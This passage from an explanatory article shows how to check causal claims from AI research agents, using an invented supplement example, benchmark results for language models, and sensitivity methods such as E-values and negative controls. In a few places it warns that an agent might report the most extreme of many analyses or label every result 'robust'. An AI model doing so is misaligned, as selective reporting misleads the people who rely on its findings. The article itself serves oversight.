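| Exercises | 98 / 1,820 (5.4%) | 84 / 1,260 (6.7%) | 0.81 |
| Doesn't exercise | 70 / 980 (7.1%) | 140 / 1,540 (9.1%) | 0.79 |

After adjustment the risk ratio is about 0.80, although the true value is 1. The agent could truthfully report that it adjusted for exercise, but the adjustment would have removed only about a fifth of the apparent benefit. A person checking the claim should therefore ask how well each variable measures what it stands for.

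### How adjusting for a collider creates bias

Now suppose there is no confounding and the supplement has no effect, so 224 of the 2,800 users and 224 of the 2,800 non-users have heart disease. The supplement's label recommends a yearly heart check-up. Half of the healthy users have had one, compared with a quarter of the healthy non-users. Among people with heart disease, seven in eight have had one, whether or not they take the supplement.

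| Check-up | Users: cases / adults | Non-users: cases / adults | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 196 / 1,484 (13.2%) | 196 / 840 (23.3%) | 0.57 |
| No | 28 / 1,316 (2.1%) | 28 / 1,960 (1.4%) | 1.49 |

Without adjustment, the risk ratio is 1, which is correct. Adjusting for check-ups gives about 0.64. Among people who had a check-up, many users went because of the label, while non-users were more likely to have gone because they were ill.

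An agent can make this mistake even if its model doesn't include check-ups. If it adjusts for cholesterol, which is recorded only for people who had a check-up, the software will usually drop everyone else. The risk ratio among the remaining adults is 0.57. Each exclusion in the code therefore needs as much scrutiny as an adjustment.

### Adjusting for measured variables

Adjustment is the only design available for the supplement survey. It assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who take the supplement and those who don't would have had the same average risk without it. It also needs overlap, meaning that each group of people with the same characteristics includes some who take the supplement and some who don't. If nearly all health-conscious people took it, the estimate of their risk without it would depend on the few who didn't.

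Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe two routine checks that Netflix's research agent carries out:

- **Balance:** after any reweighting, the average of each recorded characteristic should differ between the groups by less than 0.2 standard deviations.
- **Overlap:** each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, known as the propensity score, should be between 0.1 and 0.9.

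In one study, a company wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment makes subscribers more likely to stay. Without special tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a regression with reasonable controls and wrote a polished report. With the tools, the same model's estimate of the effect was a quarter as large. Most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new type, and early adopters tend to be unusually keen customers, so the tools dropped everyone whose probability of trying it was too high or too low.

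The smaller estimate is probably more trustworthy, but the true effect is unknown. Dropping people also changed what was being estimated, since the new estimate applies only to subscribers who could plausibly have ended up in either group. An agent that trims its sample has to report this next to the result.

The usual failure is a confounder that nobody measured. Balance checks can't detect it, because they cover only the recorded characteristics.

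### Comparing changes over time

Difference-in-differences, the main design in about three quarters of the APE papers, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose one region starts giving out the supplement, and three years later its rate of heart disease has fallen from 9% to 7%. In a similar region without the programme, the rate has fallen from 8% to 7.5%. The estimated effect is −2 − (−0.5), or a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. The regions can start at different levels, but the design assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which is called the parallel trends assumption.

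Analysts usually check whether the regions were moving in parallel beforehand, but a non-significant difference is often weak evidence that they were. If the gap was already changing by 0.5 points a year, and the test measures that change with a standard error of 0.4, the test will miss it about three times out of four. Yet over three years that change would account for the entire 1.5 points. The person checking should look at the confidence interval for the earlier trend and ask whether a trend inside it could explain the result.

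Another failure is common when regions start the supplement at different times. Suppose the supplement cuts risk by one point in its first year and by another point each year after that. Region A starts in 2021 and region B in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, risk falls by one point in both, so comparing B with A shows no effect even though both regions benefit. Standard regressions can include such comparisons without warning. Comparing each region only with regions that haven't started yet or never do avoids this problem.

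Timing can also undermine a causal reading because people may change their behaviour once a programme is announced, or another policy may start in the same year. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, turned such concerns into an 11-item checklist for an AI auditor. The auditor caught eight of 11 flaws that the researchers had planted in a made-up study, while a keyword search caught two. On five real papers, however, it completed 33 assessments and in 25 of them rated the risk higher than two human annotators had agreed. Its warnings are useful as a list of places to look, but an assumption isn't necessarily false because a paper doesn't test it.

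### Instruments, cutoffs and genes

An instrumental variable is something that changes who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a health service sends vouchers for the supplement to randomly chosen adults. The vouchers raise use from 30% to 50% and lower the rate of heart disease from 8% to 7.6%. If the vouchers work only by getting people to take the supplement, then the supplement lowered the rate among those they persuaded by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or two percentage points.

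The exclusion restriction requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the envelope also contains a leaflet about exercise, and the leaflet by itself lowers risk by 0.1 points. The estimate is then wrong by 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or half a point. If the vouchers had raised use by only one percentage point, the same leaflet would cause an error of 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or ten points, which is more than the whole original risk. A weak instrument, one that barely changes who gets treated, can therefore turn a small violation into a large error. Researchers can use the data to check whether an instrument is weak, and a common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be above 10 in the regression of treatment on instrument, but no such test can prove that the exclusion restriction holds.

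Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. If doctors offer the supplement free to everyone whose blood pressure reading is 140 or more, patients at 139 and 140 should be almost identical apart from the offer. This fails if people can sort themselves across the cutoff, for instance if a nurse rounds 139 up to 140 for patients who ask. A checker should count how many people fall just below and just above the cutoff, since a sudden jump suggests sorting. Age, smoking and other characteristics from before the offer shouldn't jump at the cutoff either. Even a sound result applies only to people with readings near 140.

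Mendelian randomization, the method behind Kosmos's SOD2 finding, uses inherited gene variants as the instrument. To study the supplement, an agent could use variants that raise blood levels of the same nutrient. The method most often fails because a gene has several effects. If a variant also lowers cholesterol directly, it can protect the heart even if the nutrient does nothing.

A useful check is to calculate a separate estimate from each variant by dividing its effect on heart disease by its effect on the nutrient. If every variant affects heart disease only through the nutrient, the estimates should agree apart from chance. An outlier needs investigating, but agreement isn't conclusive, because all the variants could also affect heart disease through the same other pathway. The variants may also be more common in some ancestral populations than in others, which can reintroduce confounding.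 Finally, a slightly higher nutrient level from birth may not have the same effect as a pill taken from age 50.

### Emulating a trial with medical records

An agent can use medical records to follow people over time, but it can easily start the follow-up period at the wrong point. Suppose it has two years of records for 10,000 patients and is studying a supplement that has no effect on heart disease. In the first year, 400 patients develop heart disease. At the start of the second year, half of the remaining 9,600 begin taking the supplement, and 192 people in each half develop heart disease during that year.

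| How the agent defines the groups | Users: cases / adults | Others: cases / adults | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who ever took it, compared with everyone else | 192 / 4,800 (4%) | 592 / 5,200 (11.4%) | 0.35 |
| Both groups followed from the start of year two | 192 / 4,800 (4%) | 192 / 4,800 (4%) | 1.00 |

The first definition makes a useless supplement look as if it prevents two thirds of cases. People had to get through the first year without heart disease to count as users, but not to count as nonusers. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because in studies of deaths, anyone counted as a user must have survived the waiting period.

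Target trial emulation helps to prevent it. The analyst describes the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it with the records. Netflix's agent follows the same approach, and Chou and colleagues say that thinking about the ideal experiment helps to pin down the assumptions. For the supplement:

| Part of the trial | Description | What to check in the agent's code |
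|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults without heart disease who don't yet take the supplement | Eligibility uses only information from before the start date |
| Treatments | Start one dose a day, or don't start | Later behaviour doesn't decide who belongs to which group |
| Assignment | By chance | Adjustments use only characteristics recorded before the start date |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | Eligibility, treatment and follow-up all begin on the same day |
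| Outcome | First diagnosis within five years | Both groups have the same chance of a diagnosis if they fall ill |

As noted in the plan for the holdout, the invented survey may have recorded only whether people take the supplement now. If so, it fails the check in the first row. Emulating a trial fixes timing errors like these, but confounding remains because nobody assigned the supplement at random.

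### How well agents choose a design

In *CauSciBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues gave language models more than 300 causal questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. The models had to choose the method and variables, calculate the effect and interpret it. One question asks how education affects earnings. The data include whether each person's county had a four-year college, and the reference solution uses this as an instrument. A model that simply regresses wages on education fails to recognize the instrumental-variable design.

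The models often did just that. On questions from real studies, they performed as follows (the method score is an F1 score, which combines how often a choice of method is right with how many of the right uses it finds):

| Model | Method score | Right outcome | Right treatment | Right controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 93% | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 95% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 95% | 79% | 55% |
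| OpenAI o3 | 65 | 95% | 83% | 52% |

All four models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The method score more than tripled from the weakest model to the best, but the choice of controls hardly improved. GPT-5-mini also scored about 82 for method on both the textbook and the simulated questions but 54 on real studies, so a good result on those questions may not carry over to real research.

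*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.3, on 174 questions. The model had to name the design and specify every part of it, including the estimand and the controls.

| Design | Questions | Right design | Every part right | Median error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 96% | 11% | 21% |
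| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| All, including one trial | 174 | 81% | 38% | 14% |

The 38% makes the model look worse than it was. In 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, it gave the effect at the cutoff the wrong technical name, which needn't change the estimate. All 24 wrong designs in the adjustment row come from versions of one study of home visits to infants, which the model mistook for a randomized trial. Sawarni and colleagues attribute this to the word "assignment" in the question, but the model may have recognised the original study, which was a randomized trial before methodologists removed part of the treated group to introduce confounding.

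The missing controls are more serious. The model left out necessary controls in 42 cases and included harmful ones, such as variables that the treatment had changed, in ten. An accurate estimate also doesn't show that the design is right. The model misdescribed the design in most of the questions in the adjustment row, yet its typical estimate for them was within 4% of the reference.

### How well agents carry out a design

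Carrying out a design is a separate skill. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had seven models analyse simulated studies with known reference estimates. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 66 (15.5%) failed, 40 because the estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. When estimates had to be within 10% of the reference, 27% of the analyses failed.

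Agreement between models didn't guarantee a correct answer. On a discontinuity task, models from two companies both returned 5.075, but the reference answer was 1.428. Both had made the same mistake about which data to include.

In another experiment, models first committed to a design, then wrote code for it. They recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When given the reference designs instead, they did so in 51.5%. Most of the remaining failures seem to have been code that didn't run. An agent can often fix such code on a second try, but these models didn't get one. In cases where the code ran with both designs, the reference design raised the success rate from 36% to 98.5%. This suggests that the design was the harder part, although the reference version also included instructions on details such as the form of the standard error.

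Even when the study design is fixed, the quality of the code can vary enormously. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked Codex 5.2 for 20 separate scripts to analyse 7,700 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition. Three scripts didn't run, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Eight performed about as well as the middling human entries, but none matched the best.

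Tested code can prevent much of this. On a sample from the same competition, Netflix's agent was competitive with the human methods because it filled in a standard notebook instead of writing its own statistical code. The developers also tried it on a job training programme that had raised earnings by $1,794 in a randomized trial. They replaced the trial's control group with people from ordinary surveys. A simple comparison then made the programme appear to lower earnings by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other. The agent's median error was 52% of the true effect with the first survey and 19% with the second. Arguably the most useful result was that its AI critic rejected the comparison with the first survey in 19 of 20 attempts because the groups overlapped so little.

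AI can improve the statistical methods used to estimate causal effects. *Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI* describes a system that repeatedly revises its own estimators, the procedures that turn data into an estimate. None of the 58 human entries in a recent competition beat its best estimator on every measure.

*Causal AI Scientist*, the self-correcting system mentioned earlier, also automates the choice of design. It selects a method with a decision tree and switches to another if tests of the first one's assumptions fail. Its developers report that it had the best average performance across several model families, though some strong models did better with other prompts. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (2026), a separate comparison, reports less favourable results. On three sets of questions, Causal AI Scientist chose the right method more often than a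 plain agent on one and less often on the other two. Its relative errors were larger on all three (54%, 16% and 32%, compared with the plain agent's 31%, 11% and 18%). A fixed decision tree may improve a weak model's results but worsen a strong one's.

### When the agent can run experiments

An agent that can intervene doesn't have to rely on existing data, but it still has to choose informative experiments. In October 2026, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *ACED* with simulated systems such as greenhouses and hospital wards. Something has gone wrong in each system, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. To pass, the agent must achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement and correctly explain the cause.

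GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The models failed at different stages. In the researchers' trace of single runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control by itself in only 59% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94%, but often missed the right dose or combination. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

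When agents had found a working fix, they explained it correctly only 55% of the time, so a successful intervention is poor evidence for the agent's account of why it worked. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested the top few found working fixes for 51% of the systems, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 53%. A search that starts from misleading correlations can still succeed if the candidates are tested experimentally.

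The same models did much better when the question already named the comparison to make. On a set of simple yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly with at least one version of the agent. ACED assigns causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses or hospitals helps little. ACED therefore doesn't measure how well an agent, or a person, can use such knowledge to rule out a confounder.

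### What a person still has to supply

Choosing an estimator does not justify the assumptions behind it. Many agents now use "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcome and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. If both models leave out health-consciousness, both can be wrong, and the supplement agent could replace its simple division with one of these estimators and still report a benefit that doesn't exist.

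The critic in Netflix's agent separated accurate estimates from inaccurate ones on simulated data from the 2016 competition. The organisers had made sure that those datasets included every confounder, so this result doesn't show that the critic would notice if one were missing.

*InterveneBench* (2026) asks models for four things: the identification strategy, the variables, the critical assumptions and the tests used to check the design. A person can ask an agent for the same list, then take the assumptions to someone who knows the subject. These are the questions that the data usually can't answer:

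| Design | Question for someone who knows the subject |
|---|---|
| Adjustment | Why did one person take the supplement when a similar person didn't? |
| Difference-in-differences | What else changed in the region when the programme started? |
| Instrumental variable | Could the voucher affect the heart in any other way? |
| Regression discontinuity | Who knew about the cutoff, and could they alter a reading? |
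| Mendelian randomization | What else do these genes do? |
| Trial emulation | When did people really start, and why did a doctor record the diagnosis? |

An agent can suggest answers and find relevant papers, but somebody has to check even a plausible answer against how the programme, clinic or survey worked, perhaps by phoning the people who ran it.

A dietitian might say that people often start taking the supplement after a health scare, which would tend to make it look harmful, or as part of a wider effort to live better, which would make it look protective. The survey data cover neither reason. Unless someone can explain why otherwise similar adults made different choices, the agent's "prevents" should become "is associated with".

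## Measuring how much hidden confounding would overturn a claim

A dietitian may know how else supplement users differ from non-users, but an analyst can't adjust for a difference that isn't in the survey data. The analyst can still calculate how strong such a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the agent's result by itself. Someone who knows the subject can then judge whether a confounder that strong is likely to exist.

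### The bounding factor

The calculation comes from Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. It describes a confounder by two strengths. For a trait that raises the risk of heart disease, such as not exercising, they are:

- a = share of non-users with the trait ÷ share of users with it
- b = risk of heart disease with the trait ÷ risk without it, within each group

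Suppose the supplement does nothing and a share p of non-users has the trait. The share among users is then p ÷ a, and the non-users' risk divided by the users' risk is:

- apparent ratio = (1 + (b − 1) × p) ÷ (1 + (b − 1) × p ÷ a)

If a is above 1, this ratio rises as p rises. Since p can't exceed 1, setting it to 1 gives the largest ratio that the confounder could produce:

- bounding factor = a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

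Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same limit holds for confounders with many levels and for several confounders acting together.

In the first exercise example, 60% of non-users and 20% of users don't exercise, so a is 3. Not exercising doubles the risk, so b is 2, and the bounding factor is 3 × 2 ÷ 4, or 1.5. The agent's ratio of 0.75 compares users with non-users. Inverted, it is 1.33, which is less than 1.5, so a confounder with these strengths could explain it.

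The bounding factor of 1.5 is a worst case that would require every non-user and a third of users to be inactive. With the actual shares of 60% and 20%, the apparent ratio is 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or 1.33, which matches what the agent found. If only 3% of non-users and 1% of users had a trait with the same two strengths, it would distort the result by about 2%.

### The confounding E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single number, the confounding E-value. (It is unrelated to the e-values that some statisticians use in place of p-values.) They set the two strengths equal and solved for the smallest value that could explain the whole association:

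- E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio, or its reciprocal if the ratio is below 1. For the supplement, the formula gives 1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33) ≈ 2.0. A hidden trait that is twice as common among non-users and doubles the risk of heart disease could explain the result. If one of these associations is stronger, the other can be weaker. For example, a trait three times as common among non-users would need to raise the risk only 1.6-fold.

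VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the confidence limit closest to 1. Here that limit is 0.91, which gives an E-value of about 1.43. A confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.43 each could be enough to make the interval include 1.

| Association | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
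| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02 to 14.36) | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The supplement and heart disease (invented) | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.91) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. To fully explain the link between the two, the gene would have to be about 21 times as common among smokers and multiply the risk of cancer by 21, assuming equal strengths. The leukaemia result is much more fragile, and VanderWeele and Ding thought a confounder with strengths of 1.4 was quite plausible. The supplement result has the same E-value for its interval, so it deserves similar caution. A low E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, not that there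 is no effect.

### Comparing the E-value with known confounders

An E-value of 2.0 means little until someone compares it with real confounders. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, advise researchers to name the likely hidden confounders and look up their strengths in studies that measured them. The variables in the current study can also serve as a guide. For the supplement, an invented comparison might look like this:

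| Trait | Source | How much more common among non-users | Effect on risk | Bounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | This survey | 1.4 times | 2 times | 1.17 |
| Low income | This survey | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.08 |
| Not exercising | Another survey | 3 times | 2 times | 1.50 |

Hidden confounding could overturn the agent's result only with a factor of at least 1.33. Neither smoking nor low income is strong enough on its own, but lack of exercise is. This gives the person checking the claim a specific rival explanation and a reason to look for data on exercise.

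*Causality or confounding?* applies this approach to ultra-processed food and weight gain. It identifies several real traits that could weaken or remove the association. The calculation for a tendency to overeat could only be rough, because there wasn't enough data on how strongly that tendency is linked to eating such food.

An E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome, after adjustment for the measured variables, to explain away a result. If an agent has already adjusted for education, occupation and home ownership, unmeasured income may add little further confounding. An E-value of 2.0 is therefore more reassuring after careful adjustment than after none. The supplement agent's ratio is unadjusted, so its E-value is less reassuring.

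### Criticisms of the E-value

Critics say that the E-value only transforms the risk ratio and adds no information about actual confounders. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, agree that it is a transformation but argue that the new scale is easier to judge. They imagine two studies with the same risk ratio of 1.18 and intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. Many readers would treat the two as similar evidence, but the E-values for the intervals are 1.24 and 1.49. This defence is fair as long as someone then judges whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

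Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values. Researchers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main results in only 14 of them. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to matter and 1.88 where they thought it was likely to, so their conclusions seem to have had little to do with the size of the E-value. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warn that automatic calculation may become an excuse not to think about confounding. This is an obvious risk with agents because they can attach an E-value and the word "robust" to every result.

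A more technical dispute concerns studies with many hidden confounders. In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients and treated 14 recorded variables as if they were the only confounders. Patients who took certain painkillers had 1.24 times the risk of a psychiatric diagnosis before adjustment and 1.15 times after, so leaving out all 14 confounders caused a bias of only 7%. The unadjusted result had an E-value of 1.79, but the two combined strengths of the confounders were 9.93 and 261.

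The strengths were so large because the definition compares the most extreme combinations of traits, even if hardly anyone has them. Someone reassured by an E-value of 1.79 would have badly underestimated the strengths, but knowing them would have led that person to expect far more bias than there was.

VanderWeele and colleagues had suggested dividing hidden confounders into a few broad categories, which removes most of the bias and gives much smaller strengths. They also advised looking for better data if several strong confounders are missing. Sjölander and Greenland doubt that anyone can guess the strengths of such hypothetical categories, and point out that a study with large strengths may have little bias. Both sides accept that the E-value is useful for assessing a single known confounder, as with exercise in the supplement survey.

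The E-value also ignores measurement error, selection bias and selective reporting. If an agent runs 60 analyses and reports the most extreme risk ratio, it also reports the largest E-value. A person should correct for that selection before calculating the E-value. With the Bonferroni correction, the supplement's interval includes 1, so its E-value is 1 and no confounding is needed to overturn the finding.

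Some researchers report E-values with suitable caution. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of a group of diabetes drugs, gives an E-value of 1.63 for its main estimate and 1.16 for the interval. It warns readers not to treat these numbers as evidence of causality.

### An alternative for regressions

Economists and political scientists often estimate effects with linear regression, which gives a difference instead of a risk ratio. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden confounder by how much of the remaining variation it explains once the measured variables have explained what they can. Let D be the share it explains in the treatment and Y the share it explains in the outcome. Then:

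- bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √(Y × D ÷ (1 − D))

The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of people minus the number of quantities estimated. The robustness value is the size that D and Y must reach, if they are equal, for the bias to cancel the whole estimate. An analyst can calculate it from an ordinary regression table by dividing the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) by the square root of the degrees of freedom. If the result is f, then:

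- robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the supplement, the t-value is about 2.9, f is 0.039 and the robustness value is 3.8%. A confounder that explains 3.8% of the variation in each of supplement use and heart disease could account for the entire gap. One that explains 1.3% of each could make the gap non-significant.

The robustness value guarantees that a confounder is too weak to cancel the estimate only if the shares of variation it explains in the treatment and in the outcome are both below that value. In the exercise example, exercise explains only 0.8% of the variation in heart disease, well below the robustness value of 3.8%, but it also explains 17% of the variation in supplement use, and together these are exactly enough to cancel the estimate.

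In their own example, Cinelli and Hazlett examine whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more supportive of peace. Attackers had little information about individuals, but they singled out women for sexual violence. A researcher could therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden trait was likely to predict injury as well as gender did. The researcher could then calculate the most bias that a confounder as strong as gender could cause.

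Leaving out a confounder also distorts the apparent strength of the measured variables. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr* that using a measured variable's apparent strength directly in the calculation can greatly underestimate the bias, and they provide software that accounts for the distortion. The argument about gender still has to come from knowledge of the attacks. How best to use such knowledge in these calculations remains an open problem, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025).

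### Negative controls

The methods so far show how much confounding a claim could survive. A negative control can reveal whether confounding is present. It is an exposure or outcome that should show no effect, so if the analysis finds one anyway, something is wrong with the analysis or the data. For the supplement, the check could go like this:

1. Name the suspected confounder, such as health-consciousness.
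2. Choose an outcome that it would influence but the supplement couldn't. Accidental injury is a candidate, because health-conscious people may drive more carefully and drink less.
3. Run the agent's code again with the same people and adjustments, changing only the outcome from heart disease to injury.
4. See whether the supplement appears to prevent injuries.

Suppose 210 of the 2,800 users and 280 of the 2,800 non-users had an accidental injury last year. The risk ratio is 0.75, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.89. The supplement can't prevent car crashes, so this suggests that users differ from non-users in some way that affects their health. The same difference could explain the heart disease result, although it need not affect both outcomes equally.

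Finding no difference in injuries would be less informative. If there were only 28 injuries in each group, the ratio would be 1, but the interval would run from 0.59 to 1.68, so a bias as large as the supplement result could still be present. The confounder may also affect injuries differently from the main outcome. People who exercise may be careful drivers but get more sports injuries, and the two tendencies could cancel out. It is best to use several negative controls and choose them before seeing the results, so that neither the agent nor the person can keep only the reassuring ones.

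Observational studies had suggested that flu vaccination greatly reduces deaths among older people. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues used the records of about 72,500 Americans aged 65 or over to compare deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the flu season, when the vaccine could hardly have saved anyone. Vaccinated people already had a much lower risk of death, with a risk ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.56 during the season. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. The vaccine may still save lives, but these comparisons couldn't show how many.

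### Calibrating a result with many negative controls

One negative control may be unusual, but fifty can show how far a method typically strays from the right answer. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international network of researchers who study health records, uses this approach, called empirical calibration:

1. Experts choose dozens of outcomes that the treatment shouldn't affect.
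2. The researchers run the same analysis on each one.
3. They work out the average error and how much the errors vary beyond what chance would produce.
4. They judge the main result against this spread of errors instead of assuming that the method has no bias.

Suppose the supplement appears to protect against 50 unrelated conditions, with an average risk ratio of 0.85. On a logarithmic scale, the average error is −0.16, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.10 after allowing for chance. The agent's result is −0.29, with a standard error of 0.10, which is only 0.13 below the average error. The combined uncertainty is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14, so the p-value rises from 0.0035 to about 0.37. If the same bias applies to heart disease, the corrected risk ratio is about 0.88, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.16.

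In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues applied calibration to published observational studies of drug safety and estimated that at least 54% of the statistically significant findings would no longer be significant. That figure depends on the negative controls having the same kinds of bias as the original questions. Calibration will hide real effects if the controls are more confounded than the original questions, and will leave some bias in place if they are less confounded. Agents can easily run 50 extra analyses, but experts still have to confirm that each control is suitable.

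### How observational estimates compare with trials

Researchers can measure confounding directly when the same question has been studied in a randomized trial. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde devised the job training test that Chou and colleagues later gave Netflix's agent. He replaced the trial's control group with people from surveys. The standard methods of his time gave widely varying estimates, and many were far from the trial's result.

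Imbens and Xu reassessed these data in 2024. When they restricted the comparison to people who resembled the trainees, modern methods gave fairly consistent estimates. But some of the same methods also produced an "effect" on earnings from before the training began. Earlier earnings are a negative control, so the agreement between methods didn't show that they had removed the confounding.

Hormone therapy is the best-known medical example. In the Nurses' Health Study, women who took hormones after menopause had a risk ratio of 0.61 for coronary heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 16,000 women, found that a common combination of hormones raised the risk by 29%. The E-value for 0.61 is about 2.7, higher than the supplement's, but it doesn't reflect an important flaw in the observational analysis, which compared current users with women who weren't taking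 hormones. Many of those users had already got through the risky early period of treatment. When Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data and followed women from the time they started treatment, the ratio was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 overall. Both estimates were uncertain, but neither showed the large benefit found earlier.

A larger comparison comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. Wang and colleagues (2023) reported these results:

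| Trials | Correlation between estimates | Agreement on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| 16 that the data could imitate closely | 0.93 | 94% |
| 16 that the data could imitate only loosely | 0.53 | 56% |

The close imitations matched the trial results very well. An imitation could be loose if, for example, patients in the trial began treatment in hospital, because insurance claims contain little information about the drugs given there. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to differences in the question studied rather than to confounding. Wang and colleagues also divided the imitations into close and loose after the main analysis, so the division could exaggerate the contrast between them.

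The 94% is a poor guide to the supplement claim. The project chose trials that seemed feasible to imitate, and mostly compared people taking one drug with people taking another, so both groups had seen a doctor and started treatment. Supplement users decide for themselves whether to take them, and the agent compared these users with people who may have had no interest in their health.

### Asking a language model for missing confounders

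Language models can suggest confounders within seconds and are a sensible tool for this, but there is limited evidence that they find the right ones. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four medical models on Taiwanese insurance records of patients with acute heart disease. Their system divided patients into groups with different apparent treatment effects, and the models proposed confounders from the variables that defined the groups. Experts then reviewed the proposals.

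For one treatment, the four models named nine conditions between them, but all four agreed on only diabetes and high blood pressure. The suggestions were medically reasonable, but they came from conditions already in the data, so this didn't test whether the models could think of one that nobody had recorded.

The researchers measured success by the width of the confidence intervals, which for the other treatment fell from 0.260 to 0.133 after three rounds. This shows that the estimates became more stable, but not that they became less biased.

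Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) tested models against lists of confounders that experts had chosen for the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial. The models were only slightly more likely to label a variable a confounder when the experts had chosen it than when they had rejected it. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question and the order of the options. Newer models may do better, but in the GPT-5.3 results described earlier, some controls were still missing and others were harmful.

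An agent that automatically adjusts for a wrongly suggested confounder can bias its estimate. The suggested trait may be a mediator or a collider, or it may influence only who gets the treatment, in which case adjusting for it can amplify the bias from a hidden confounder. A person should ask the model to explain how each suggested trait affects both supplement use and heart disease, check the evidence for both links, and estimate how strong each link is. Traits that pass this review can go into the bounding-factor table even if the survey didn't measure them.

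The Coronary Drug Project also shows that adjusting for many characteristics doesn't rule out hidden confounding. Among men who received a placebo, about 15% of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. The capsules contained no drug, so the gap came from differences between the men. After the original researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics, the figures were still about 16% and 26%. Decades later, Murray and Hernán (2016) reduced the gap to about 2.5 percentage points, a difference compatible with zero, by using newer methods and adjusting for changes in the men's health during the trial.

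## Testing whether a claim could be proved wrong

Before paying for more tests, a person should check that some possible result would count against the claim. A claim can fail this check because it is loosely worded, as in "the supplement helps people whose bodies respond to it", or for other reasons.

### Claims that fit any result

A claim is unfalsifiable if no result could contradict it. One common cause is a model with too many free parameters, the numbers that an analyst adjusts to fit the data. Suppose the survey records five doses of the supplement, and the agent fits a curve with five parameters. The curve will pass exactly through the five observed risks whether they fall, rise or zigzag, so the fit is no evidence for it. A straight line has only two parameters, so it could easily have missed some of the points. The five-parameter curve becomes testable if the agent keeps its shape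 unchanged and uses it to predict the risks in a new survey.

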